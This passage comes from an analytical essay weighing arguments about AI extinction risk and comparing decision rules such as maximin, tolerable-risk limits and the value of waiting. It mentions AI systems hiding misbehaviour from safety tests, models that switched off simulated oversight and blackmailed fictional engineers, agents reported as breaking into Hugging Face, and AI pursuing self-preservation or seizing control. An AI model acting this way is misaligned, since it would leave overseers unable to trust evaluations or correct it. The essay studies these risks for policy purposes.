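They are closer to Bengio than to Yudkowsky, because they don't commit to an account of exactly how AI would destroy humanity, and a 5% risk is enough for their conclusion. They also acknowledge that their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain how people will survive. A sceptic can object that this treats the danger as the default. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who agrees with much of the paper, describes the paper as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity.

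The 5% also covers a much longer period than most estimates. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and a drastic loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. Over a thousand years, a constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, adds up to a 63% chance of disaster. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues stress that alignment could fail at any point during the period they consider. Their figure therefore can't confirm Hinton's, which is about the next few decades.

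### What doubt does to each argument

A prediction that depends on several steps can't be more likely than its least likely step. Suppose someone persuades Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would have only an even chance of overpowering humanity. His estimate of disaster by that route then falls to 50% at most, however sure he is about the effects of training. Bengio could accept the same even chance without changing his conclusion. To defeat the uncertainty argument, a critic has to show that a necessary step is extremely unlikely, or that engineers have a working method of control.

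Relying on one story also fails to persuade people who don't believe it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create. Vredenburgh discusses another possibility, that widespread use of AI could gradually make economic, military and political systems fragile until a shock causes them to collapse, as in a financial crisis.

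The uncertainty argument can include all these dangers, which makes it harder to refute but also frustrating to argue with. A critic who spends a year showing that one scenario can't happen may find that the argument's supporters have moved on to another.

Yudkowsky and Soares also treat expert disagreement differently from Bengio, who uses it as a premise. They regard it as an afterthought and advise people to judge the arguments for themselves. On the book's website, in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they call the disagreement a sign that the field is immature and "alchemy-like". They write that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a global catastrophe. In contrast, two of the three Turing Award winners behind modern AI warn about superintelligence, and the third, LeCun, is dismissive.

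Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. When physicists still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can grow capable systems without understanding them, so Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow larger and larger bombs while still arguing about how the bombs worked.

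This is a good argument for caution, but it also counts against their confidence. If the science of AI is at the stage of alchemy, it's hard to see how anyone could be 95% sure what a superintelligence will want. They accept that disagreement doesn't prove their thesis and say only that it fits their picture better than it fits a mature science, but disagreement fits Hinton's "We really don't know" at least as well.

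According to the same page, Hinton's "independent personal assessment" puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%, although he usually says 10% to 20%. "Independent" presumably means before he allows for the opinions of colleagues who disagree. If so, the gap between the two figures is how much their disagreement lowers his estimate.

### What good behaviour in tests would show

Suppose a new AI system behaves well throughout a series of safety tests. Nora, who accepts the uncertainty argument, began with a 10% estimate that the system was dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a safe system is five times as likely as a dangerous one to behave this well, so she divides her odds by five and gets 1 to 45, or about 2%.

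Victor, who accepts the confident mechanism argument, began at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. He expects dangerous systems to behave well in tests too, because they would know people were watching. He thinks a dangerous system is 0.9 times as likely as a safe one to produce these results. The results therefore lower his odds only to 17.1 to 1, or about 94.5%.

To see whether the starting estimate or the view of the tests matters more, one can swap their views of the tests.

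| Person | Estimate before | Likelihood of the results if dangerous, relative to safe | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 10% | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Nora, with Victor's view of the tests | 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| Victor | 95% | 0.9 | 94.5% |
| Victor, with Nora's view of the tests | 95% | 0.2 | 79% |

Victor hardly changes his estimate because he thinks the tests are uninformative. If he shared Nora's view of them, a second independent series would lower his estimate from 79% to 43%. With his own view, he would need 28 independent series to bring it below 50%. And the series wouldn't really be independent, since a system that could fool one test could probably fool the others.

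His view of the tests has a reasonable basis. Carlsmith, whose estimate of the risk is far lower, also expects more capable systems to be better at working out what people want to see and which misbehaviour people would catch. He therefore expects fewer warning signs as AI advances, whether or not alignment has improved. A developer who punishes lying may only teach a system "don't tell lies that would get detected". Good behaviour from a very capable system could mean either that it is safe or that it is good at hiding misbehaviour.

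Victor's view is still falsifiable, because other evidence could change his mind. A reliable way to read a system's goals from its internal workings would do it, and so would tests that a deceptive system couldn't recognise. Weaker systems also provide evidence, since Carlsmith expects them to misbehave more often in situations where people will notice. If developers had spent years trying to provoke weaker systems into seeking power and had never succeeded, Victor should have become much less worried. In fact, models have switched off simulated oversight and blackmailed fictional engineers, which supports his view.

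Yudkowsky's version is harder to test, because he expects many problems to be invisible in weaker systems. If good behaviour doesn't count as evidence in weak systems because they are too weak, or in strong ones because they are too clever, then it never counts. The only remaining evidence would come from looking inside the system, which nobody can yet do well enough, or from building a superintelligence, which he expects would kill everyone. He could still be right, but people who don't already share his confidence have little reason to adopt it.

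Bad behaviour in the tests would change Nora's mind much more than Victor's. Suppose 95% of safe systems would pass. Nora thinks only 19% of dangerous ones would, so a failure raises her estimate of the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 64%. Victor thinks 85.5% of dangerous systems would pass, so a failure raises his estimate only from 95% to 98%. Someone who finds good test results reassuring has to be ready to be seriously alarmed by bad ones.

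### The change of tone in 2026

Bengio and Hinton sounded more alarmed in the autumn of 2026. That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *‘Godfather of AI’ explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, some of which happened after it added extra safeguards.

Yoshua Bengio was more careful than the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), which makes him sound certain. He said "there's a reason that companies are saying" that AI is moving too fast and that people are losing control. He seems to agree with the companies, since he added that people like him had expected this for a long time. But he called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" among the possible outcomes, and said that even the shutdown of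 a banking system would be very serious.

Hinton described something close to Yudkowsky's mechanism. In Ma's account, Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton thinks greater intelligence might make people safer if the AI's main concern were their well-being, but says that at present AI systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given. Even without a malicious user, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

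Hinton says "may" there, where Yudkowsky would say "will". But Hinton isn't always so careful, and he also said that an AI much smarter than people "just will take control away from us" a lot of the time, because taking control is how to get things done.

The two arguments therefore differ in degree. Bengio and Hinton have always needed mechanisms, because without one a catastrophe would be merely possible. Bengio's four-event formula, for example, already included self-preservation in 2023. Bengio and Hinton use such mechanisms to argue that catastrophe is plausible, while Yudkowsky and Soares use them to argue that people should expect it.

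The 2026 incidents mainly strengthen the premise that nobody knows a reliable way to control AI. They reveal little about whether a superintelligence could defeat all of humanity, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. The scientists' alarm is roughly how Nora ought to react when a system fails its tests, so it doesn't replace the uncertainty argument.

Reassuring evidence should also be able to change the scientists' tone. Bengio was optimistic about his own research in January 2026 and alarmed about the wider industry in September, so he may not have changed his mind. But if he now believes that people are losing control, that is a claim about the present. Several years in which agents stayed within their limits would count against it, but would do much less to refute the claim that "nobody knows".

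### What each side says against the other

People who expect disaster object that saying "we can't rule it out" doesn't persuade anyone to act. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had been advising on AI grants, writes in *Book Review* that he asked MIRI what it could offer that better-known organisations couldn't, and it answered "moral clarity". He counts himself among the majority of people in AI safety who are "uncertain and confused". A government that hears only that scientists are uncertain may fund some research and wait. MIRI thinks humanity probably wouldn't survive waiting, and if it is right, cautious language understates the danger.

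People who accept the uncertainty argument can reply that Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than their evidence justifies. Grace notes that nobody has measured whether the pressures pushing AI towards goals are strong enough to cause a disaster. Carlsmith is much less confident than Yudkowsky, but he still worries that his own picture is "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such pictures generally turn out wrong. He also points out that most of the people he talks to most about AI already worry about it, which is probably even more true at MIRI.

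MIRI's complaint is about how people react to the uncertainty argument, and could be correct even if the argument is sound. The complaint about confidence is more damaging, because it concerns whether disaster is the expected outcome. But someone can reject that confidence and still think the danger is large. If they think each of Yudkowsky's four steps is 70% likely, they get a 24% chance of disaster if anyone builds a superintelligence, which is higher than the 10% to 20% that Hinton usually gives.

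## Rules for choosing when catastrophe is possible

Turning a probability into a decision requires a rule for choosing. Decision theory, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain results, contains several such rules, which support different decisions about AI. Bengio writes as though science had settled which rule to use, since he says that following "scientific decision theory" leads to the precautionary principle.

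### One choice under four rules

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let companies build superintelligence. If it lets them and the system is safe, the outcome is worth 100, in arbitrary units. If it lets them and there is a catastrophe, the outcome is worth −L, where a larger L means a worse catastrophe. If it holds them back, the outcome is worth 40 whether or not the system would have been safe, because people keep the technology they have but miss most of the benefits of superintelligence.

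If p is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − Lp. That is more than 40 only if

p < 60 / (100 + L).

For L = 1,000 the threshold is about 5.5%, and for L = 10,000 it is about 0.6%. A government that believed the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% should therefore go ahead in the first case and hold back in the second. Two governments that agree about the odds can make opposite choices if they disagree about how bad extinction would be.

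Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of going ahead is −L and the worst outcome of holding back is 40, so maximin favors holding back whatever the values of p and L, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion.

Minimax regret compares each outcome with the best one the government could have had if it had known the facts. If superintelligence would have been safe, a government that held back gets 40 instead of 100, a regret of 60. If it would have been catastrophic, a government that went ahead gets −L instead of 40, a regret of L + 40. A government following the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smaller, so it holds back whenever L + 40 is more than 60, or L is more than 20. Any loss large enough to count as a catastrophe would exceed 20 on this scale.

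A tolerable-risk limit sets a fixed maximum for p, regardless of the benefits. The choices below follow from the four rules when p is 1% and the limit is one in a million.

| Rule | Holds back when | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | p is above 60/(100 + L) | Go ahead | Hold back |
| Maximin | always | Hold back | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | L is above 20 | Hold back | Hold back |
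| Tolerable-risk limit | p is above the limit | Hold back | Hold back |

Maximin and minimax regret don't require an estimate of p, but in this example, someone who uses either rule because they have no idea of the odds acts as if they were very pessimistic. Maximin always leads to the same choice as being certain of catastrophe. Minimax regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected value with p at 50%. Both probabilities are far higher than Hinton's 10% to 20%.

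So decision theory leads to precaution only if one adds a cautious rule, or uses expected value and thinks that p and L are large enough.

Bengio reasons more like someone using expected value when he discusses the benefits of AI. He says that any rational decision has to weigh the pros against the cons, and he imagines medical breakthroughs that quickly double life expectancy. If pursuing them risks everyone dying or losing their freedom, he thinks the bet "is not worth much".

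The arithmetic is less one-sided than Bengio suggests. Suppose the average person has 40 years left and the breakthroughs would add 80. If p is the chance that the bet kills everyone, taking it gives each person an expected 120(1 − p) years, and never taking it gives 40. The bet therefore offers more years of life as long as p is below two thirds. Hardly anyone would accept a risk close to two thirds on humanity's behalf, so people must care about something this sum leaves out, such as future generations or avoiding the worst outcome for its own sake. Bengio's alternative is also better than never having the cures, since he proposes finding them "a bit later" and with less risk.

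### When it is reasonable to ignore the odds

Maximin is absurd as a rule for everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option because its worst outcome is one unit better, even if the worst case has only a 1% probability.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted it, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), to cases that meet certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are four:

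- Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. In the superintelligence example, the guaranteed minimum is 40, the possible gain above it is 60, and the unacceptable outcome is −L.

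The condition about probabilities is awkward for anyone who also cites a figure such as 5% or 10%. The two are consistent, because someone can be sure that a risk is between 0.1% and 20% and have no idea where in that range it lies. Such an estimate is insecure enough for Gardiner, but it still makes maximin unnecessary if L is large enough. If L is 100,000, holding back has the higher expected value at any risk above 0.06%, and the whole range is above that threshold. Maximin matters when L is 1,000, because the threshold is then 5.5%, which falls inside the range.

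People who cite a 5% risk to show that the danger is serious can't then object that the odds are unknowable when a critic uses the same 5% in a cost-benefit analysis, because that objection applies equally to their own use of the number.

They do have another defence, which is to give bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown odds. One simple version replaces the probability of the good outcome with its square, so that a 90% chance of success counts as only 81%. In the superintelligence example this roughly halves the thresholds, from 5.5% to 2.8% for L = 1,000 and from 0.6% to 0.3% for L = 10,000. Someone who reasons this way can be more cautious than expected value allows, but still has to take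 the probability into account, unlike someone who uses maximin.

Gardiner's condition that people care relatively little about the possible gains fits AI worst. Bengio agrees that humanity could benefit "immensely" if people solved the problems of control and politics, and a patient whose disease AI could cure cares a lot about that gain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction then meets the condition almost by definition. But the conclusion now depends entirely on that value judgment, and someone who would accept a one in a trillion risk of extinction to cure cancer rejects it.

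Extinction is clearly unacceptable, so AI meets the condition about outcomes. It also seems to meet the condition about realism, though only narrowly, since Uuk and colleagues' verdict was "weakly plausible". The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this kind of condition the "anti-paranoia requirement".

Steel has a more general objection. As he describes Gardiner's rule, it applies when the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires very little sacrifice, and in such a case almost any sensible rule would recommend the precaution. Maximin's success there is therefore no reason to trust it when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. Holding back superintelligence would probably require a large sacrifice and carry a risk of failure, so Gardiner's argument supports caution about AI less than it first appears to.

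### How ignorance makes extremes more important

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studied the small chance of damage far beyond the best estimates. He found that, under some conditions, even ordinary expected-value calculations start to resemble maximin.

Whether the expected number of deaths is finite depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size increases. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance of a disaster that kills 10 people, a one in 100 chance of one that kills 100, a one in 1,000 chance of one that kills 1,000, and so on without end. Each size of disaster adds one expected death, so the total grows without limit. A probability distribution whose extremes stay this likely has a "fat tail". If each tenfold larger disaster were instead a hundred times less likely, the successive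 sizes would add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would never exceed about 1.1.

Weitzman showed that ignorance can produce fat tails. Scientists have only a limited record from which to estimate how widely the climate could vary, so they can't rule out much wider variation than they have seen. Allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely than the best estimate suggests. In his model, new data reduce the problem but don't remove it. He found that the effect can easily outweigh discounting, the practice of counting future losses for less than present ones.

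The main criticism comes from another economist, William Nordhaus, who pointed out that the expected loss becomes infinite only if the tail is fat and people's possible losses have no limit. If the disasters in the example can kill at most the eight billion or so people now alive, the expected number of deaths is only about ten. As the free-market energy blog MasterResource sums up his criticism, a fat tail alone doesn't make cost-benefit analysis break down.

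Extinction caps the possible loss, at least for someone who counts only people now alive, so Weitzman's result doesn't make the expected loss from AI infinite. The worst cases can still provide most of the expected loss, as the pessimist's estimate did in Bengio's average. But holding back might also have rare and terrible consequences, and the calculation has to include them too.

### Whether caution forbids everything

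The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle. His central objection, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that the principle's strong form leads "in no direction at all". Since every option carries some risk, a rule against taking risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, a drug might kill some patients, but others might die if regulators keep it off the market.

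*Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, a philosophy paper on precaution, asks whether slowing AI research would help to prevent extinction or would delay major improvements in the lives of millions. Governments disagree about this too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He wanted allies to share in the benefits. Others fear that if democracies hold back, China will build the most powerful systems first.

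Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Both habits may lead people to exaggerate the danger of AI, since they don't feel the lack of a cure that doesn't exist yet and films have made murderous machines easy to imagine. But the same habits can also make people complacent. Bengio worries that governments will take the danger of a rival's supremacy more seriously than loss of control, because centuries of armed conflict have made a rival's supremacy the more familiar danger.

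The usual reply is to restrict the principle to plausible harms of comparable gravity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Neither is usually true. Steel looked at past cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation. In another case, the precaution was a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is a fair point about how regulators usually behave, but stopping superintelligence would be a much bigger step than requiring a warning label.

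Restricting the rule to harms as grave as extinction deals fairly well with untreated disease. Disease kills tens of millions of people every year, so delaying cures would do terrible harm, but humanity would survive and could still find the cures later. The restricted rule would therefore not forbid the delay.

It works much less well against the fear of a rival's victory. Bengio himself warns that advanced AI could help autocrats stay in power and might "even bring about an autocratic world government". Many people would consider such a government nearly as bad as extinction if it lasted forever. He replies that an uncontrolled superintelligence "would not respect any border", so it wouldn't matter which country had built it. That is a good reason to think racing won't protect anyone from loss of control, but it doesn't show that holding back is safe.

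Steel saw why a threshold of plausibility can't solve this problem alone. If the harmful effects of a precaution also pass the threshold, the principle recommends both for and against the precaution. He therefore requires precautions to be proportionate, which he defines by two tests:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

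The rule "if an activity could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, stop it" recommends a worldwide ban on superintelligence. But if the only way to enforce the ban were to threaten nuclear powers with war, the same rule would forbid enforcing it. Steel uses the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 to make a similar point about preemptive war. The rule would easily allow safety tests before release, because nobody has a plausible account of how they could end civilisation. Steel's version therefore gives guidance, but it favours moderate measures over the most drastic ones.

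When going ahead and holding back could both end in catastrophe, choosing between them requires comparing the odds. Suppose holding back also has a chance q of ending in −L. With L = 10,000 and p = 5%, going ahead has an expected value of −405, and holding back is better as long as q is below about 4.4%. As L grows, the difference between 100 and 40 matters less, until the choice depends only on whether p or q is larger.

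Maximin cannot decide between the options here, because both have the same worst outcome. In other cases it can even count against precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail, and in every case would harm the animals that drink there. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favors doing nothing. Minimax regret favors adding the chemical, because the largest regret is 5 from adding it and 7 from doing nothing.

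A pause in AI development that might fail is in the same position as the iron acetate. In the worst case, a less careful developer causes a catastrophe anyway, and the countries that paused have also lost the benefits AI would have brought them before it. Maximin would therefore reject the pause, which can't be what people who cite the precautionary principle want.

Sunstein accepts worst-case reasoning in some cases. In *Laws of Fear* he calls maximin appealing when a risk could be catastrophic and science can't assign probabilities to the worst cases, and in *Averting Catastrophe* he says that governments may need it. In *‘We simply do not know’* he notes that some people think AI poses such a risk, including a risk of human extinction. So he and Bengio disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sunstein objects to precautions that exchange one catastrophe for another, so a supporter of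 holding back has to show that holding back would make the worst outcomes less likely.

### Setting a limit on the risk

A government could instead fix the highest risk of extinction it will tolerate and require developers to stay below it. Russell favours this approach. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

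Russell models his proposal on nuclear power. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a meltdown. Extinction is much worse, so he thinks its limit should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, explains the proposal using a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, ten times Russell's figure, and an extinction risk of one in 100 million.

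Real reactors have done worse than either nuclear figure. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Newer designs should be much safer, but the evidence for a figure like one in ten million comes from engineers' calculations about how pumps, valves and power supplies fail, because the operating record is far too short to test it.

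Russell concludes in the 2025 interview that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The heads of leading AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, according to the same article. A 10% risk is ten million times a limit of one in 100 million. Russell's smaller ratio makes sense if the 10% is spread over a century, or about 0.1% a year. Even if the executives overestimate the danger a thousandfold, the yearly risk would still be a hundred times the limit.

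Russell's limit is also far stricter than an expected-value rule that counts only people now alive. A one in 100 million chance each year of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. AI that carried a slightly higher risk and saved a thousand lives a year would exceed the limit, even though it would save far more people than it would be expected to kill. Justifying the limit by expected value therefore requires giving great weight to future generations.

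The best argument for a fixed limit is probably one that doesn't depend on how bad extinction is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hansson's complaint that ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them or whether people took the risk willingly. A few companies are deciding whether to build superintelligence and would collect much of the profit, while everyone alive would bear the risk of extinction. People generally think it's worse to gamble with someone else's life than with their own, even when the odds are good.

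The limit can still take benefits into account. Explaining the nuclear comparison, Koch says people accept the risk of a meltdown "because the benefit is clear and the safeguards quantifiable". If nuclear power produced no electricity, nobody would tolerate even a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown.

Proving that the risk from AI is below such a limit would be harder than setting the limit. By the 3/n rule, a track record could show that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million only after about 300 million years without a catastrophe. A developer would therefore need a theory from which to calculate the risk.

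Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students propose that companies make that calculation. They call the result a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* traces the name to the physicist Arthur Compton, who said in 1959 that he had approved the first nuclear test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million. Those odds are about 33 times higher than Russell's standard allows.

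PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. He thinks that if several companies agreed on a method and did the calculation, the results would create political pressure for safety. He may be right, but without a theory like the one Compton had, the results would depend mostly on what each company assumed. The calculations would be useful mainly because outsiders could see those assumptions and challenge them.

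Until someone has a theory good enough for the calculation, Russell's limit would act as a moratorium on any system that could plausibly get out of control. Russell would presumably accept that, since he said in 2023 that people without an answer to the control problem should stop the research.

### A limit of zero

Bengio set a stricter limit in October 2026, in an open letter to AI researchers, including those he had trained. He wrote the letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, for the news site Transformer. He noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had given speeches to the Security Council that were very similar to his own, and then wrote, "We need to slow down. No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable."

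The second sentence, read literally, sets the limit at zero. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal rule of this kind from the philosopher Martin Peterson, which removes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. In the superintelligence example, the rule removes going ahead if p is above zero. But holding back also has some chance of catastrophe, so the rule removes that too, leaving the government with no options.

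A limit of zero on the chance of catastrophe would forbid most other things as well. Research on dangerous viruses has some chance of starting a global pandemic, and air travel has some chance of spreading one. No amount of testing could show that a system meets the limit, because the bound of 3/n on its failure rate never reaches zero, however many tests (n) it passes. Developers would also get no credit for reducing risk. A company that cut its risk from 10% to one in a billion would make the world much safer, but its work would be just as unacceptable as before.

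Bengio's own work would fail the test. He says in the same letter that he founded a non-profit organisation to build AI that is safe by design, and that he has never been more confident of being on a path to AI that people can control. But he could still be wrong, and a mistake in an AI that everyone trusted could be catastrophic.

He almost certainly doesn't mean the sentence literally. In 2024 Bengio wanted the probability of extinction to be "infinitesimal" and objected to experiments with a "non-trivial" risk, and both terms allow some risk. Two weeks before the letter, he had called for governments to license advanced AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. In that speech, which he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he also said that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and must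 carry liability insurance. Products approved by regulators in all three industries sometimes kill people, and requiring insurance implies that harm is still possible.

The sentence makes more sense as an answer to executives who say that their technology has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and build it anyway. Objecting to that doesn't require a limit of zero, because maximizing expected value already rules out a 10% risk in the superintelligence example for any L above 500, including 1,000.

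A licensing authority would need a more definite rule. Critics can object that nobody can yet measure whether a system meets Russell's limit of one in 100 million, but a developer would at least know what it had to prove.

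## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A government that doesn't yet know how dangerous a system is may be able to wait until the danger is better understood. If the harm would be permanent and people will know more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. This form of the argument uses ordinary expected values, so it doesn't require maximin or a high probability of catastrophe.

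Economists first worked out the value of waiting while studying the protection of nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that people could preserve or develop before anyone knew how much it was worth in its natural state. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". Economists now call the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value".

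The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if the information is there and 60 if it isn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. Someone who waits to find out can still clear the forest if the information isn't there, so they get 320 or 140, instead of the 320 or 60 they would get by committing now to preserving it forever.

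Arrow and Fisher's conclusion is compatible with taking some irreversible actions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn will always understate the case for preservation, but that immediate development can still be the right choice if it is valuable enough.

### Waiting to build superintelligence

Suppose that never building superintelligence is worth 0, building it successfully is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If p is the probability of catastrophe, building now has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 1,000p. Waiting reduces the benefit by 5% but reveals whether the system is safe. A government that waits gets 95 if the system is safe, and 0 if it is unsafe, because the government then chooses not to build it. The expected value of waiting is therefore 95(1 − p).

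| Probability of catastrophe | Build now | Wait and find out | Wait, learn nothing, then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | 85.5 | −14.5 |
| 1% | 89 | about 94 | about 84 |
| 0.1% | 98.9 | about 94.9 | about 93.9 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, building now is worse than never building, but waiting preserves most of the benefit. At 1%, a government should prefer building now to never building, but should still wait if it can. At 0.1%, the danger is too small to justify the delay, so building now is the best choice.

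A government that would otherwise build gains 1,000p on average by finding out first, because it avoids a loss of 1,000 with probability p. Waiting gives up 5(1 − p) on average. The two are equal when p is about 0.5%. If waiting gave up 30% of the benefit instead of 5%, the break-even probability would be about 2.9%.

Waiting has no advantage unless the government learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing and then builds, it faces the same danger for a smaller benefit, so it would have done better to build at once. At 10% it would do better never to build, but it could have decided that without waiting. The OECD likewise says that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance.

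The argument also depends on the harm being permanent. If people could switch off a dangerous system after it had done only 10 units of damage, building now at a 10% risk would be worth 89, more than the 85.5 from waiting. LeCun hopes that AI will become safe as aircraft did, which in effect assumes that most failures will be limited and reversible.

### Learning with time and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to the spread of AI through an economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities. The social planner who makes the decisions is risk-neutral, meaning that she maximises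 expected value.

She should adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster once she is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Each year without a disaster lowers her estimate of the risk. For example, suppose she starts out believing there is a 10% chance of a disaster, which would take ten years on average to appear. Ten years without one would lower her estimate to about 3.9%, and twenty would lower it to about 1.5%.

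Their most surprising result is that when the possible damage is large, a technology that grows faster should generally spread more slowly. Faster growth makes the technology more capable, and so more damaging if it goes wrong. It also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small fraction of the total. In this model, AI's enormous benefits are a reason for patience, though people in a hurry to build it often cite them as a reason not to delay.

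Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage. But the disasters they consider are ones such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that subtracting damage from output may not be a suitable way to model extinction.

Their result also depends on how the planner learns. In their model, evidence arrives at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, which favors waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that they are more likely to notice harms the more they use it.

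Suppose his model has two equal periods and harmful AI does damage worth five times its benefit. Without any learning, adopting AI is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If full adoption reveals the harm after one period and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 33%, because the first period also works as a test. If people can't stop, they should be more careful, and at a 20% probability of harm the best plan is to begin with half the possible adoption and expand only if no harm appears.

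Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Learning by use makes sense for those, but much less sense for an AI that might kill everyone the first time it fails. His criticism still applies to superintelligence in another way, because twenty years without a disaster are not evidence that a superintelligence would be safe if nobody has built one. People would have to find that out through research.

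### How much extinction risk growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Jones's planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Nobody learns anything about the danger while the AI runs. The best running time depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

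Suppose someone who consumes ten times the minimum needed to stay alive could become a hundred times richer, but only by risking death. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, it would triple, and the person should accept up to a 67% chance of death. If well-being is instead 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum, it is already 0.9 and can never exceed 1. The person should then refuse any risk above 10%, however rich they could become. But if AI also lowers death rates, Jones's planner tolerates much more risk, because people then stand to gain longer lives as well as more consumption.

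Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much risk a planner should tolerate under a wider range of assumptions. They assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over all the important decisions, since slow human decisions would hold the economy back. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and might grow by 30% with one, but if the AI that takes over has the wrong goals, everyone dies immediately.

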